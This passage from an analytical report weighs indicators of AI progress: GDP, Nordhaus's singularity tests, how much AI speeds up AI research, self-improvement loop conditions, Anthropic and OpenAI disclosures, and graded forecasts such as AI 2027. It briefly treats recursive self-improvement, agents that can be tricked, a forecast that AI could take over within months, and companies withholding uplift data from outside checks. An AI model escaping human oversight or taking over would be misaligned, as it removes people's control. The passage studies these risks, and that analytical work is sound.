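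Ordinary revisions to GDP growth could hide a gap of that size. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis finds that its first estimate of a quarter's annualised growth later changes by an average of about 1.2 percentage points, up or down. If the revisions for four quarters were independent, the year's average would still move by about 0.6 points. Recessions, oil prices and interest rates cause much larger swings.

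The spread of the economists' forecasts also implies that GDP can reveal a very large boom but hardly anything smaller. Karger and colleagues pooled the individual forecasts of annual growth for the period to 2030. The middle 80% of the distribution ran from 0.7% to 4.6% when no scenario was specified, and from 1.2% to 6.4% in the rapid scenario. If both distributions are treated as bell curves, average growth of 4% a year would favour the rapid scenario by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, and growth of 6% by a ratio of about 5.

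Data-centre construction can also raise output before AI has made anyone more productive. The four hyperscalers' planned increase in capital expenditure for 2026 equals about 1% of American GDP, more than the 0.8-point gap. The part spent on imported chips and foreign sites does not add to American output, but the rest does, and it would continue to do so for some time after a stall.

In the survey by Karger and colleagues, most of the disagreement among economists about long-run growth remained even when everyone assumed highly capable AI. Published estimates also differ widely. Acemoglu calculated that realistic adoption would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Aghion and Bunel estimated 0.5 to 1.3 points. If experts who assume the same capability disagree this much about output, nobody can confidently infer capability from output.

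### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of a "singularity", a point after which improvements in computing make economic growth accelerate sharply. Whether this can happen depends mostly on how easily computers and software can replace labour and other ordinary inputs.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the standard model, when the price of computing falls relative to wages, the ratio of computing's share of income to labour's share changes by a factor of

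(relative price)^(1 − σ).

If the price of computing relative to labour falls to a tenth and σ is 1.25, computing's share of income rises by a factor of 1.8 relative to labour's. If the price keeps falling, computing eventually accounts for nearly all income, and the number of workers no longer limits growth. If σ is 0.8, the same price fall shrinks computing's relative share to 0.63 of its earlier level, because computers become abundant but cheap and people spend more of their income on whatever remains scarce.

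Nordhaus derived several tests from this reasoning. As a singularity approaches, growth in productivity and wages should accelerate, capital should receive a rising share of income and grow relative to output, and computers and software should make up a rising share of capital. Most of the tests were negative. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were rising, but so slowly that he put the singularity about a century away at those rates.

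His data predate the AI boom, and the tests would now give a mixed result. Output growth has not accelerated, averaging 2.4% a year over the five years to 2025. Record spending on chips and servers must be pushing up the share of information technology in capital, but that would happen even if the models had stopped improving. The tests based on productivity and wages are harder to pass through spending alone, but they require several years of data to distinguish a new trend from a temporary upswing in the business cycle.

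## How much AI speeds up AI research

The fast scenarios depend on a feedback loop in which AI companies use AI to build better AI. The quantity to watch is uplift, which is how many times faster the same researchers make progress in AI research with AI tools than without them. With an uplift of 2, they do two years' work in one.

Uplift should eventually differ widely between fast and slow scenarios, unlike revenue and adoption. It has to reach 10 or more in a scenario like *AI 2027*. People who expect bottlenecks to persist expect it to stay much lower. In a stall, it would level off once researchers had learned to make full use of existing models.

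A reliable direct measure of uplift would give earlier warning than capability benchmarks, which would reveal moderate uplift slowly. Effective computing power grows each year by a factor of about 4.5 from hardware and 2.8 from algorithms (see the section on capital expenditure). If uplift speeds up only the algorithmic part, an uplift of 1.3 raises ECI growth from 14 points a year to about 16, a change that would take over three years to detect with the error margins used earlier. An uplift of 2 raises it to almost 20 points a year, which would take about a year to detect.

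### The loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model the feedback as a loop. Research effort makes algorithms more efficient, efficient algorithms make models more capable, and capable models add to research effort. They call the acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any more people or chips. In terms of doublings, the condition is

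a × b × c > 1,

where

- a is how many times algorithmic efficiency eventually doubles when research effort doubles once,
- b is the number of ECI points gained when algorithmic efficiency doubles,
- c is the number of doublings of research effort that one more ECI point brings.

Suppose the product is 0.5 and a new idea makes algorithms 10% more efficient. The better models then lead to a further gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, for a total of about 20%. The feedback doubles the initial gain, then dies out. If the product is above 1, each round adds more than the last.

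Many people call this feedback recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about how much the term covers. METR (2026) notes that some use it for any feedback from models to better models, and others only for growth without human involvement. Someone who announces that recursive self-improvement has begun may therefore mean only that current models are helping to build better ones.

### Amdahl's law

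Companies usually publish the share of work that AI does, which is easier to measure than uplift. The earlier bottleneck formulas for research and software releases are cases of Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, which converts such a share into a speed-up:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and s is the factor by which it does so.

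| Share of time sped up, p | Speed-up if s = 10 | Speed-up if the work takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 | 1.35 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

Anthropic has published figures of 26% and 80%, but neither is a share of time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude writes over 80% of the code the company merges into its software. Suppose writing code used to take 30% of a researcher's time and Claude now does 80% of it ten times as fast. Then p is 24%, and research speeds up by a factor of 1.3, rather than the 3.6 that p = 80% would give.

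The amount of code is also a poor guide to how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But human review of the code became the company's bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Computing power for experiments is another bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went into final training runs, and most of the rest went into experiments. An agent can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment still can't run until chips are available.

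Amdahl's law also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. In an earlier survey of staff at Anthropic, 27% of the work done with Claude was work that nobody would otherwise have done. Extra dashboards would add output without bringing the next model closer, but if the added work is useful experiments that were impractical before, the formula underestimates the gain.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

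In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, which rates the company's research tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0 (work without AI) to AL5 (work without a human in the loop). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of the research work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AL3 means AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None was at AL5.

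Steady improvement could have caused the sharp rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, because a share above a fixed threshold follows the same kind of S-curve as a benchmark score. If much of the work was already near the top of AL3 in February, a modestly better model could have moved a quarter of it into AL4. The index could also rise during a stall if staff learned to delegate more to the models they already had.

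The ratings are another source of error. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's own models produced them from internal records such as Slack messages. A new rating model or a change in how staff write about their work could shift the index.

Anthropic's safety rules include a test closer to uplift, a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. The company's August 2026 risk report found that AI had significantly sped up research, but Anthropic did not believe research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In April, however, Anthropic's staff had estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive.

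Both statements could be true. If people do part of the work four times as fast, and that part used to take less than two thirds of the time, research as a whole speeds up by less than a factor of 2 (Amdahl's law). The staff may also have overestimated their gains.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's milestone describes what a system can do, so it is not comparable to Anthropic's index of how much of the work a system does.

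OpenAI also published figures on agent use. Agents put in about 3.1 workdays for every eight hours a person worked, according to Gear Live (2026). This measures effort rather than results, and OpenAI warned that overall progress "likely won't keep pace with these specific metrics". Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that it is difficult to tell how much of the increase came from agents, because the supply of computing power had also grown substantially. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. They still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue, Fortune (2026) reports.

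Naam reads the time horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks as nearly flat, but this is only weak evidence against feedback. A flat horizon would be surprising if feedback were already strong. However, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that success rates generally rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty. Most of that period came before the months Naam compared, and researchers were also giving agents longer and more complex tasks.

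AI's research judgement may matter more than any of these figures. People have delegated judgement to AI less than any other part of research, and under Amdahl's law, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits the overall speedup. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its researchers, in a test it designed itself. The models released in 2025 made the better decision half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

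### Timing developers instead of asking them

People's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work can be badly wrong. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly assigning whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have since improved so much that the 19% figure is only of historical interest, but the gap between the developers' estimates and the measured result is still a reason to distrust surveys.

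METR later tried to repeat the trial with newer tools. Some developers were no longer willing to do certain tasks without AI, so the tasks with the largest gains were probably missing from the results. In METR's May 2026 survey, technical workers estimated that AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. That points to a real improvement since early 2025, but the workers could be overestimating their gains, as developers did in the original trial.

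Public contests can be used to measure AI's contribution without relying on companies or on anyone's impressions. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. So far, 82 improvements have made the training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took people about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version. People would have achieved about a 4% improvement for that money. According to The Decoder, the models made only small contributions.

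Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly picks the fruit within its reach and leaves the rest for people or a better robot. A burst of improvements after a new agent's release may therefore be temporary. The speedrun covers only one narrow kind of research, but METR could repeat it with every new model.

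### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues use published estimates to check their condition. They set *a* at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have research staff and computing power for experiments. Their estimate of the link between computing power and capability implies that *b* is about 4.5 ECI points. The loop would then sustain itself if one more ECI point made research about 15% more productive.

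They estimate the actual gain at 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence of any uplift. If uplift rose from 1 to 4, the figure Anthropic's staff reported, research effort doubled twice over those 16 points. That makes c 0.125 and the product about 0.56. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but appears to be getting stronger.

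The 9% is an average over 16 points, and the latest points may have contributed more than the early ones. The table shows the result if the entire gain came in the second half.

| Uplift reached | Gain spread evenly over 16 points | Gain entirely in the last 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9% a point, product 0.56 | 19% a point, product 1.1 |
| 2 | 4% a point, product 0.28 | 9% a point, product 0.56 |

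The loop could already have crossed the threshold if the staff's estimate is right, but it is well below it in both columns if Anthropic is right that research is moving less than twice as fast. Whether it has crossed therefore depends mainly on the true uplift, which outsiders cannot observe.

The value of a is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would put a at about 2.1 and raise the product from 0.56 to 1.2. But with b at 4.5, tenfold growth would add 15 ECI points a year, and growth in training computing power would add about 10 more, while the index has risen by only about 14 a year. If efficiency tripled each year instead, the two would add about 17 points in total, which fits much better.

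The paper suggests a second way to estimate c, from the share of research spending that goes to running AI agents. The loop could sustain itself only if this share exceeded about half, given the paper's range of values for how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. That range rests on a 2023 study, so the threshold is very rough. No company publishes its spending share, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That computing share must have started at no more than 1%, but OpenAI did not give its current level.

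If AI research were fully automated, AI systems would make up the whole research workforce, and doubling their efficiency would let the same chips run twice as many of them. In that case b × c would equal 1, and the outcome would depend only on a. The rough value of 1 from Cunningham and colleagues is on the boundary. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that a is probably larger, because software has improved faster than research effort has grown. It names limited computing power and months-long training runs as the main obstacles, but argues that better algorithms will reduce the computing power needed for both experiments and training.

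Even a self-sustaining loop might be narrow or brief. If AI improves only one of two processes that training needs, the other soon accounts for most of the cost. Some improvements also have a hard limit. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely in work that a computer can check than in AI's broader abilities. Benchmark scores for programming and mathematics could then rise quickly while most other work changed little.

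### The shortfall against *AI 2027*

In an early 2026 self-assessment of *AI 2027*, uplift (how much AI speeds up AI research) was far behind most of the forecast's other measures. Steve Newman, who considered uplift the most important part of the forecast, wrote in Second Thoughts that it was only 17% of what had been predicted. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote the forecast, replied that the figure mostly reflects a change in their estimate of where uplift had started.

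To illustrate this with invented numbers, suppose the authors estimated that uplift was 1.30 in April 2025 and predicted that it would reach 1.60 ten months later. They then learn that it was 1.05 in April and has since risen to 1.35. Measured from their original estimate of 1.30, uplift has grown by 0.05, which is 17% of the predicted 0.30. But the actual increase, from 1.05 to 1.35, was 0.30, as predicted.

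Newman corrected his article after these replies. The 17% is therefore poor evidence that the feedback is growing more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted. It does show that *AI 2027* overestimated how much AI was already helping. In the example, uplift would reach every later level about eight months late. Lifland also called the measure "more of an educated guess", since nobody can observe uplift directly, so even the revised line could be wrong.

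### Making uplift visible

A company can stop publishing these figures when they matter most. It would have reasons to publish less if its uplift was about to cross a threshold in its safety rules or was giving it a secret lead over its rivals. Companies also have a reason to publish high figures, which appeal to customers and investors. Anthropic introduced its index about two months before its shares began trading.

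Regular publication would make a missing report informative. For example, if a company had a 5% chance of skipping a scheduled report when feedback is weak and a 40% chance when it is strong, a missing report would favour strong feedback by a likelihood ratio of 8. Anthropic plans to publish its index regularly, although it could change how the index is defined.

Outside evaluators could provide a stronger check. Anthropic has promised to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its employees, according to Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. METR's autumn study of Anthropic's unreleased models shows that such access is possible, though the study measured how fast capabilities were advancing rather than how much AI sped up research.

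METR also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. It would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. METR recommended larger and better-worded staff surveys and said the report's argument left out the possibility of a substantial acceleration before full automation.

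Laws could require developers to disclose how much AI speeds up their research, but existing rules mostly concern safety. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. It does not require them to measure the speedup.

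Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for data on research spending and for randomised trials that measure how much productivity rises as models become more capable. A company could give some teams its newest model and others the previous one, then compare how quickly they complete the same kind of research. An evaluator could publish the percentage increase in productivity per ECI point without revealing anything about the research.

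## What happened to indicators and forecasts set down in advance

Indicators are a fairer test when they are listed in advance, because anyone who chooses them after the event can find some that support their view. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (Steve Newman, January 2025) lists indicators meant to distinguish a slow path to artificial general intelligence (AGI) from a fast one. Newman defines AGI as AI that can replace people cost-effectively in more than 95% of economic activity.

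### Newman's slow and fast paths

Newman calls his slow path a lower bound on progress, leaving aside wars, other catastrophes and deliberate pauses. In this scenario, larger models bring only modest gains because good training data is hard to find. Reasoning models keep setting records, but only on self-contained tasks with clear right answers. Tasks that take people more than a few hours are especially hard for them. Agents disappoint until well after 2030. AI makes the developers' researchers about twice as fast but does not produce the new ideas they need, and investment may fall for a while. By 2035 AI is as much a part of everyday life as the smartphone, but it has not transformed the world.

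On the fast path, developers use computing power to generate training data and use AI to speed up their research. They extend reasoning methods to problems without clear answers and find ways for models to keep notes and learn from experience. Agents have mixed success in 2025 and spread widely in 2026. Even on this path, Newman could hardly imagine AGI before the end of 2028 without a lot of luck.

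Newman's list of indicators compares rapid progress with slow progress rather than with a stall, because capability keeps growing on both paths. If the world was on the fast path, he expected major progress on many of the indicators in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026.

### Seven indicators after two years

Newman wanted to see at least one more major step in reasoning models during 2025, and gains on tasks without clear right answers. The year did not impress him, and in *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, published soon after GPT-5's release in August 2025, he called the model uneventful. He thought AI still lacked something, possibly memory, continuous learning, judgement or insight, but found it harder and harder to say what.

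Progress in mathematics then far exceeded what he had asked for. His essay quotes a joke that AI may solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, before it can reliably plan a weekend in Boston. In late November 2026, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the hypothesis, and that Anthropic had since cut the machine-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

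The same newsletter describes AI as still remarkably bad at writing. One forecaster had predicted that in 2026 AI might turn a one-paragraph request into a ten-hour text adventure as good as an acclaimed game. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), the forecaster's mid-year check, reports that this clearly had not happened. AI also showed weak judgement in METR's November tests.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons in software engineering are about 20 times longer on tasks that are cheap and easy to check than on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of 4. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it estimates that horizons are a half to a third as long as on METR's. By these estimates, a model with a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks would manage easily checked jobs of about 320 hours, but ordinary company jobs of only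 5 to 8 hours. The central claim of Newman's slow path is that AI advances unevenly in this way.

Both paths allowed for disappointing agents in 2025, so that year's results could not show which one AI was on. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport concluded that nobody knew how to build the digital employees companies had promised. Coding was the exception. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reached a revenue run rate of over $500 million by September, and its use grew more than tenfold in three months.

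By August 2026, two fifths of the large firms in McKinsey's survey were scaling up their use of agents, and Mowshowitz says purchases by agents are rising rapidly. Newman's slow path did not include this much adoption so early. But his fast path also required agents to stop making silly mistakes and to resist being tricked. In spring 2026, an agent that published an iPhone app still gave Apple an invented phone number.

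Newman's slow path was clearly wrong about long tasks. Time horizons at least tripled between November 2025 and March 2026, to 16 hours or more. Real use has lagged behind. At OpenAI, people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

Adoption beyond enthusiasts is weak evidence of how fast AI is progressing. It has risen slowly among American firms, and the slow path includes slow, uneven adoption. But Newman warned that habit and regulation could delay adoption even if AGI were close.

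He hoped to see a larger model that was better across the board, preferably before the end of 2025. In early 2026, the *AI 2027* team guessed that no company had yet done a training run substantially larger than that of GPT-4.5 (February 2025). Claude Mythos Preview came closer in April 2026, scoring about five months ahead of the old trend on Anthropic's index. Later models have not improved evenly. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways, though this is one user's opinion.

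Spending on data centres kept growing geometrically, as the fast path required. The slow path includes a possible pullback in spending but no date for it, so two years of growth are only weak evidence against that path.

The last indicator was one new technique a year as important as reasoning models, whereas on the slow path such breakthroughs come only every few years. It is hard to name such a technique from 2025 or 2026, but companies may be keeping one secret. Newman also allowed that steady improvement might cross some threshold and act like a breakthrough, which makes it hard to show that this indicator was not met.

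| Indicator | End of 2025 | Late 2026 | Also on the slow path? | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning gains beyond mathematics and code | Little sign | Weak, while mathematics soared | Yes | Slow |
| Agents in open settings | Mostly poor, except in coding | Spreading, but still clumsy | In 2025 only | Fast, weakly |
| Long tasks in real use | About 5 hours on tests | 16 hours or more on tests, less at work | No | Fast |
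| Adoption beyond enthusiasts | 18% of US firms | 22% | Yes | Neither |
| Larger model, better across the board | Not seen | Partly, in Claude Mythos Preview | Larger models, but no leap | Fast, weakly |
| Geometric growth in data centre spending | Yes | Yes | Possibly, before a pullback | Fast, weakly |
| One new technique a year | None obvious | None obvious | No, one every few years | Slow |

Newman expected nearly all the indicators to show major progress in 2026 on his fast path, though he allowed that AI's strengths might make up for shortcomings in one or two respects. Progress has fallen short of that standard. His slow path has been no more accurate, because it had models getting stuck on long tasks, and they did not. Work with checkable answers has advanced about as the fast path described, while much other work is closer to the slow path.

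### Grading *AI 2027*

The authors of *AI 2027* made a more quantitative check of their own scenario. Their measure is a pace ratio, which equals 1 if reality moves as fast as the scenario and 0.5 if it moves half as fast. In its simplest form,

pace ratio = time the scenario takes to reach a level / time reality takes.

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out at the start of April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June, and OpenAI reached it by October. Counting to the middle of June and the start of October, the predicted rise takes 2.5 months and the actual rise took 6, a ratio of 2.5 / 6 = 0.42. Using the start of June instead gives 0.33, and using the end gives 0.5. The timing of a single deal can also shift the ratio, because a private company's valuation changes only when investors agree on a new price.

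When a predicted level has not been reached, one can compare the actual gain with the predicted gain. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, was forecast to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, which is 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, or a ratio of 0.19.

The table gives these two ratios and the other main results in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026).

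| Measure in 2025 | Scenario | Reality | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | 0.19 |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June | October | about 0.4 |
| 80% time horizon | model's central path | slightly ahead | 1.04 |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion | slightly above 1 |
| Computing power | | | mostly on pace |

The time horizon scored 1.04, which put it ahead of the forecast, but it would score 0.66 and fall behind if it were compared with the team's original graph, which contained an error.

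The overall grade was about 65%. The authors averaged the predictions within categories such as revenue and computing power, then combined the categories. Averaging all the predictions individually gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Both figures are higher because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. The authors preferred 65% because they consider computing power less informative about the pace of progress than capability. Individual measures can differ widely from 65%, so readers interested in revenue may draw different conclusions from those interested in programming scores.

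In August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70–90% and used 75% as its main figure. The increase since February is weak evidence that progress had sped up, because the project had also changed how it made the estimate. It had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the very low SWE-bench result, and the 2025 predictions about computing power, and it had started to estimate uplift separately for public and internal models. In February, the choice between two averages changed the figure by ten points, as much as the figure rose by August.

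The authors also use the ratio to forecast that an "automated coder" would arrive in mid-2027 at a pace of 75% and in early 2028 at a pace of 60%. At that milestone, the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. These dates imply that the scenario places the milestone about 20 months after April 2025, since 20 / 0.75 is 27 months and 20 / 0.6 is 33. The 70–90% range would then put it between about February and September 2027. This assumes a constant pace, although the pace changes in the scenario itself.

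The scenario predicted that the leading company would earn $55 billion a year in 2026, and Anthropic's run rate passed $80 billion in October. It also predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but this had not happened by August. The authors considered their prediction about public interest in AI their biggest error, though they suspected that they had chosen a poor survey to measure it.

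The time horizon is much harder to check. If progress keeps pace with *AI 2027*, the original model gives an 80% horizon of about three working weeks for the end of 2026, while the newer model gives about a year. Both are far beyond the 16 hours that METR's old tasks could measure reliably. Even a perfect measurement in December would do little to show whether the scenario was on schedule, because the two models' figures differ by a factor of about 17.

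### From behind schedule to ahead of it

In August the authors reported that AI's speed-up of research was one of the measures furthest behind the *AI 2027* scenario. By 10 November they thought it was ahead, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put the lead at five months.

They had changed their minds mainly because of METR's study of Anthropic, which found scores on the company's index rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. METR guessed that AI now causes about 80% of the extra speed, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). In August, the chance of a figure that high by November was less than 4% under even the most aggressive of the authors' models.

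This is much more than a 1.7-fold gain in researchers' productivity, because progress also depends on growth in computing power, which faster researchers do not directly increase. With the growth rates used earlier (4.5-fold a year from hardware and 2.8-fold from algorithms), algorithmic progress would have to run about 2.7 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. If Lifland and colleagues are right, AI already helps research more than it does at any point in Newman's slow path.

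Two readers debated this quantity in the comments on Newman's essay in January 2025. One gave a 20% chance that by January 2027 AI would help a leading company's researchers as much as if they all worked ten times as fast. The other expected a factor of 2 at most, because experiments need scarce chips and choosing the right ones takes a kind of judgement that AI lacked. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their own gain at a factor of about 4, though such self-reports tend to be too high.

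The estimate behind the November update is fragile. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, explains that METR's factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how hard the test questions are. At 1.1, AI would account for only a 1.08-fold speed-up. METR introduced the 80% figure with the words "We guess". It also concluded that growth in training computing power could not explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report omits the specific evidence.

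Lifland and colleagues now all expect AI that outperforms a company's best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Several methods support the date. For example, extrapolating Anthropic's automation index gives late 2027, and extrapolating the gains that staff report gives mid-2028. Much of the data comes from one company, so the methods are less independent than they appear. In August the team similarly found that three methods agreed on the date of the automated coder, but acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased when choosing the inputs.

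Their August forecast does include numerical predictions that could be proved wrong fairly soon. Kokotajlo, its most bullish author, estimated that AI made coding at the leading companies twice as fast, and that the amount by which this factor exceeded 1 was doubling every five months. At that rate, the factor would reach 3 in January 2027, 5 in June 2027, and 20, his threshold for the automated coder, in May 2028. If a well-designed trial in mid-2027 found a factor of only 2.5, it would cast serious doubt on both this forecast and the November one.

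### The panel that expected 14%

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters who make monthly predictions about AI. In a survey from 20 November to 20 December 2025, it asked them to predict the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.

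GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, five years ahead of the second forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. It adds that in earlier work, experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The previous best models had solved one each, but not always the same one, so together they had solved three. By this count, GPT-5.2 added only two problems to those AI had already solved. With so few problems, a 95% interval around its score runs from roughly 15% to 58%, and the lower end is close to the panel's forecast of 14%. The experts' forecast was still wrong, because the question was about the best score, even if luck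 contributed to it. But the result is weaker evidence that they badly underestimated what AI could do.

Other forecasters overestimated coding scores. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) collected predictions from 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025. The respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. The AI companies' combined revenue, however, was about twice what they expected.

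The S-shaped curve of benchmark scores could explain why the two groups erred in opposite directions. LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems were near the bottom of the curve, just before scores climb steeply, and SWE-bench Verified was near the top, where they flatten. Extending recent scores in a straight line gives forecasts that are too low in the first case and too high in the second, even if capability grows at a constant pace. A missed benchmark forecast is therefore poor evidence that progress has sped up or slowed down, unless the forecaster allowed for the curve.

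The panel's other forecasts may be easier to interpret. For example, its median expert expected the capacity of large data centres worldwide to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030, which is only 17% a year. Unlike a benchmark score, capacity has no upper limit of 100% and can't be inflated by training on test questions. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the panel's members expected AI to have a larger impact than they had expected nine months earlier.

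### When the expected date moves the wrong way

Forecasts of when general AI will arrive have moved much more erratically than capability. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026), timelines shortened after the first reasoning models, but by late 2025 they were longer than before those models. They then shortened again. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) gives the example of the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and two months later called them "alien tools" that were shaking up his profession.

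The same thing happened on a smaller scale on the forecasting site Metaculus. Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 major model releases, and the median forecast date for general AI moved later around 13 of them. A new release does not reduce what AI can already do, so these movements must reflect something other than the direction of progress.

One explanation is disappointment, since a model can be better than the last and still worse than forecasters had expected. Another is that the expected date depends on two estimates:

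years left = remaining distance / speed.

Benchmark scores can beat forecasts even as a forecaster reasonably moves the expected date of AGI later. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is 60 ECI points away and that the index rises by 12 points a year, which implies a wait of five years. After a year of strong results, the forecaster raises the estimated pace to 15 points a year. But models that score very well on the tests still fail at ordinary work, so the forecaster also decides that AGI is 90 points away. The expected wait is now six years.

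This makes the expected date a poor indicator of pace. Forecasting next year's revenue or score on a named test doesn't require guessing how far away AGI is. For example, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) forecast that METR's time horizon would double about every 170 days over the next two years. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes in August 2025, the horizon would have reached about 7.5 hours by the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and about 9 hours by the end of March. METR's estimates were about 12 hours and at least 16 hours, respectively. The first gap is well within the margin of error, but the second suggests that the forecast was too slow.

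Kokotajlo's changing forecasts show how noisy predicted dates can be. His median for strong AGI moved from 2028 to 2030 between April and November 2025. By April 2026, his median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November 2026, he returned to expecting an intelligence explosion in 2027. Over the same period, the yearly gain on the ECI stayed between about 12 and 17.5 points. Someone relying on the dates would have inferred a slowdown and then a sharp acceleration, both much larger than any change in the index.

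Other people revised their forecasts in the same month. Paul Christiano, who had long expected a gradual build-up, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, presents these revisions as responses to METR's report and notes that many sceptics remain. The revisions are not further evidence of rapid progress for anyone who has already taken the report into account.

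## Telling a technical stall from a shortage, a credit squeeze or a pause

Public test scores can stay flat for at least five reasons:

- Current methods have stopped yielding gains, perhaps because good training data has run out.
- Developers have too little computing power.
- Developers or their suppliers can't raise enough money.
- Developers have paused training or are withholding finished models.
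- The tests have hit their ceiling.

How long a flat stretch will probably last depends on its cause. A technical stall could last years, but a pause can end as soon as a company releases a model it has withheld. The table shows the pattern each cause should produce in the other indicators. The entries are judgements, and two causes can act at once.

| Cause | Capability scores | Capex | Credit spreads | Chip and power prices | Revenue | Release dates |
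|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods stop yielding gains | Flat at all developers, even on hard tests | Rises for a year or more, then falls | Widen once lenders notice | Fall after companies cut orders | Grows, but more slowly | Regular, with small gains |
| Too little compute | Slower growth, mostly in the largest models | High, with late deliveries | Little change | Rise | Held back by capacity | Late, with limits on use |
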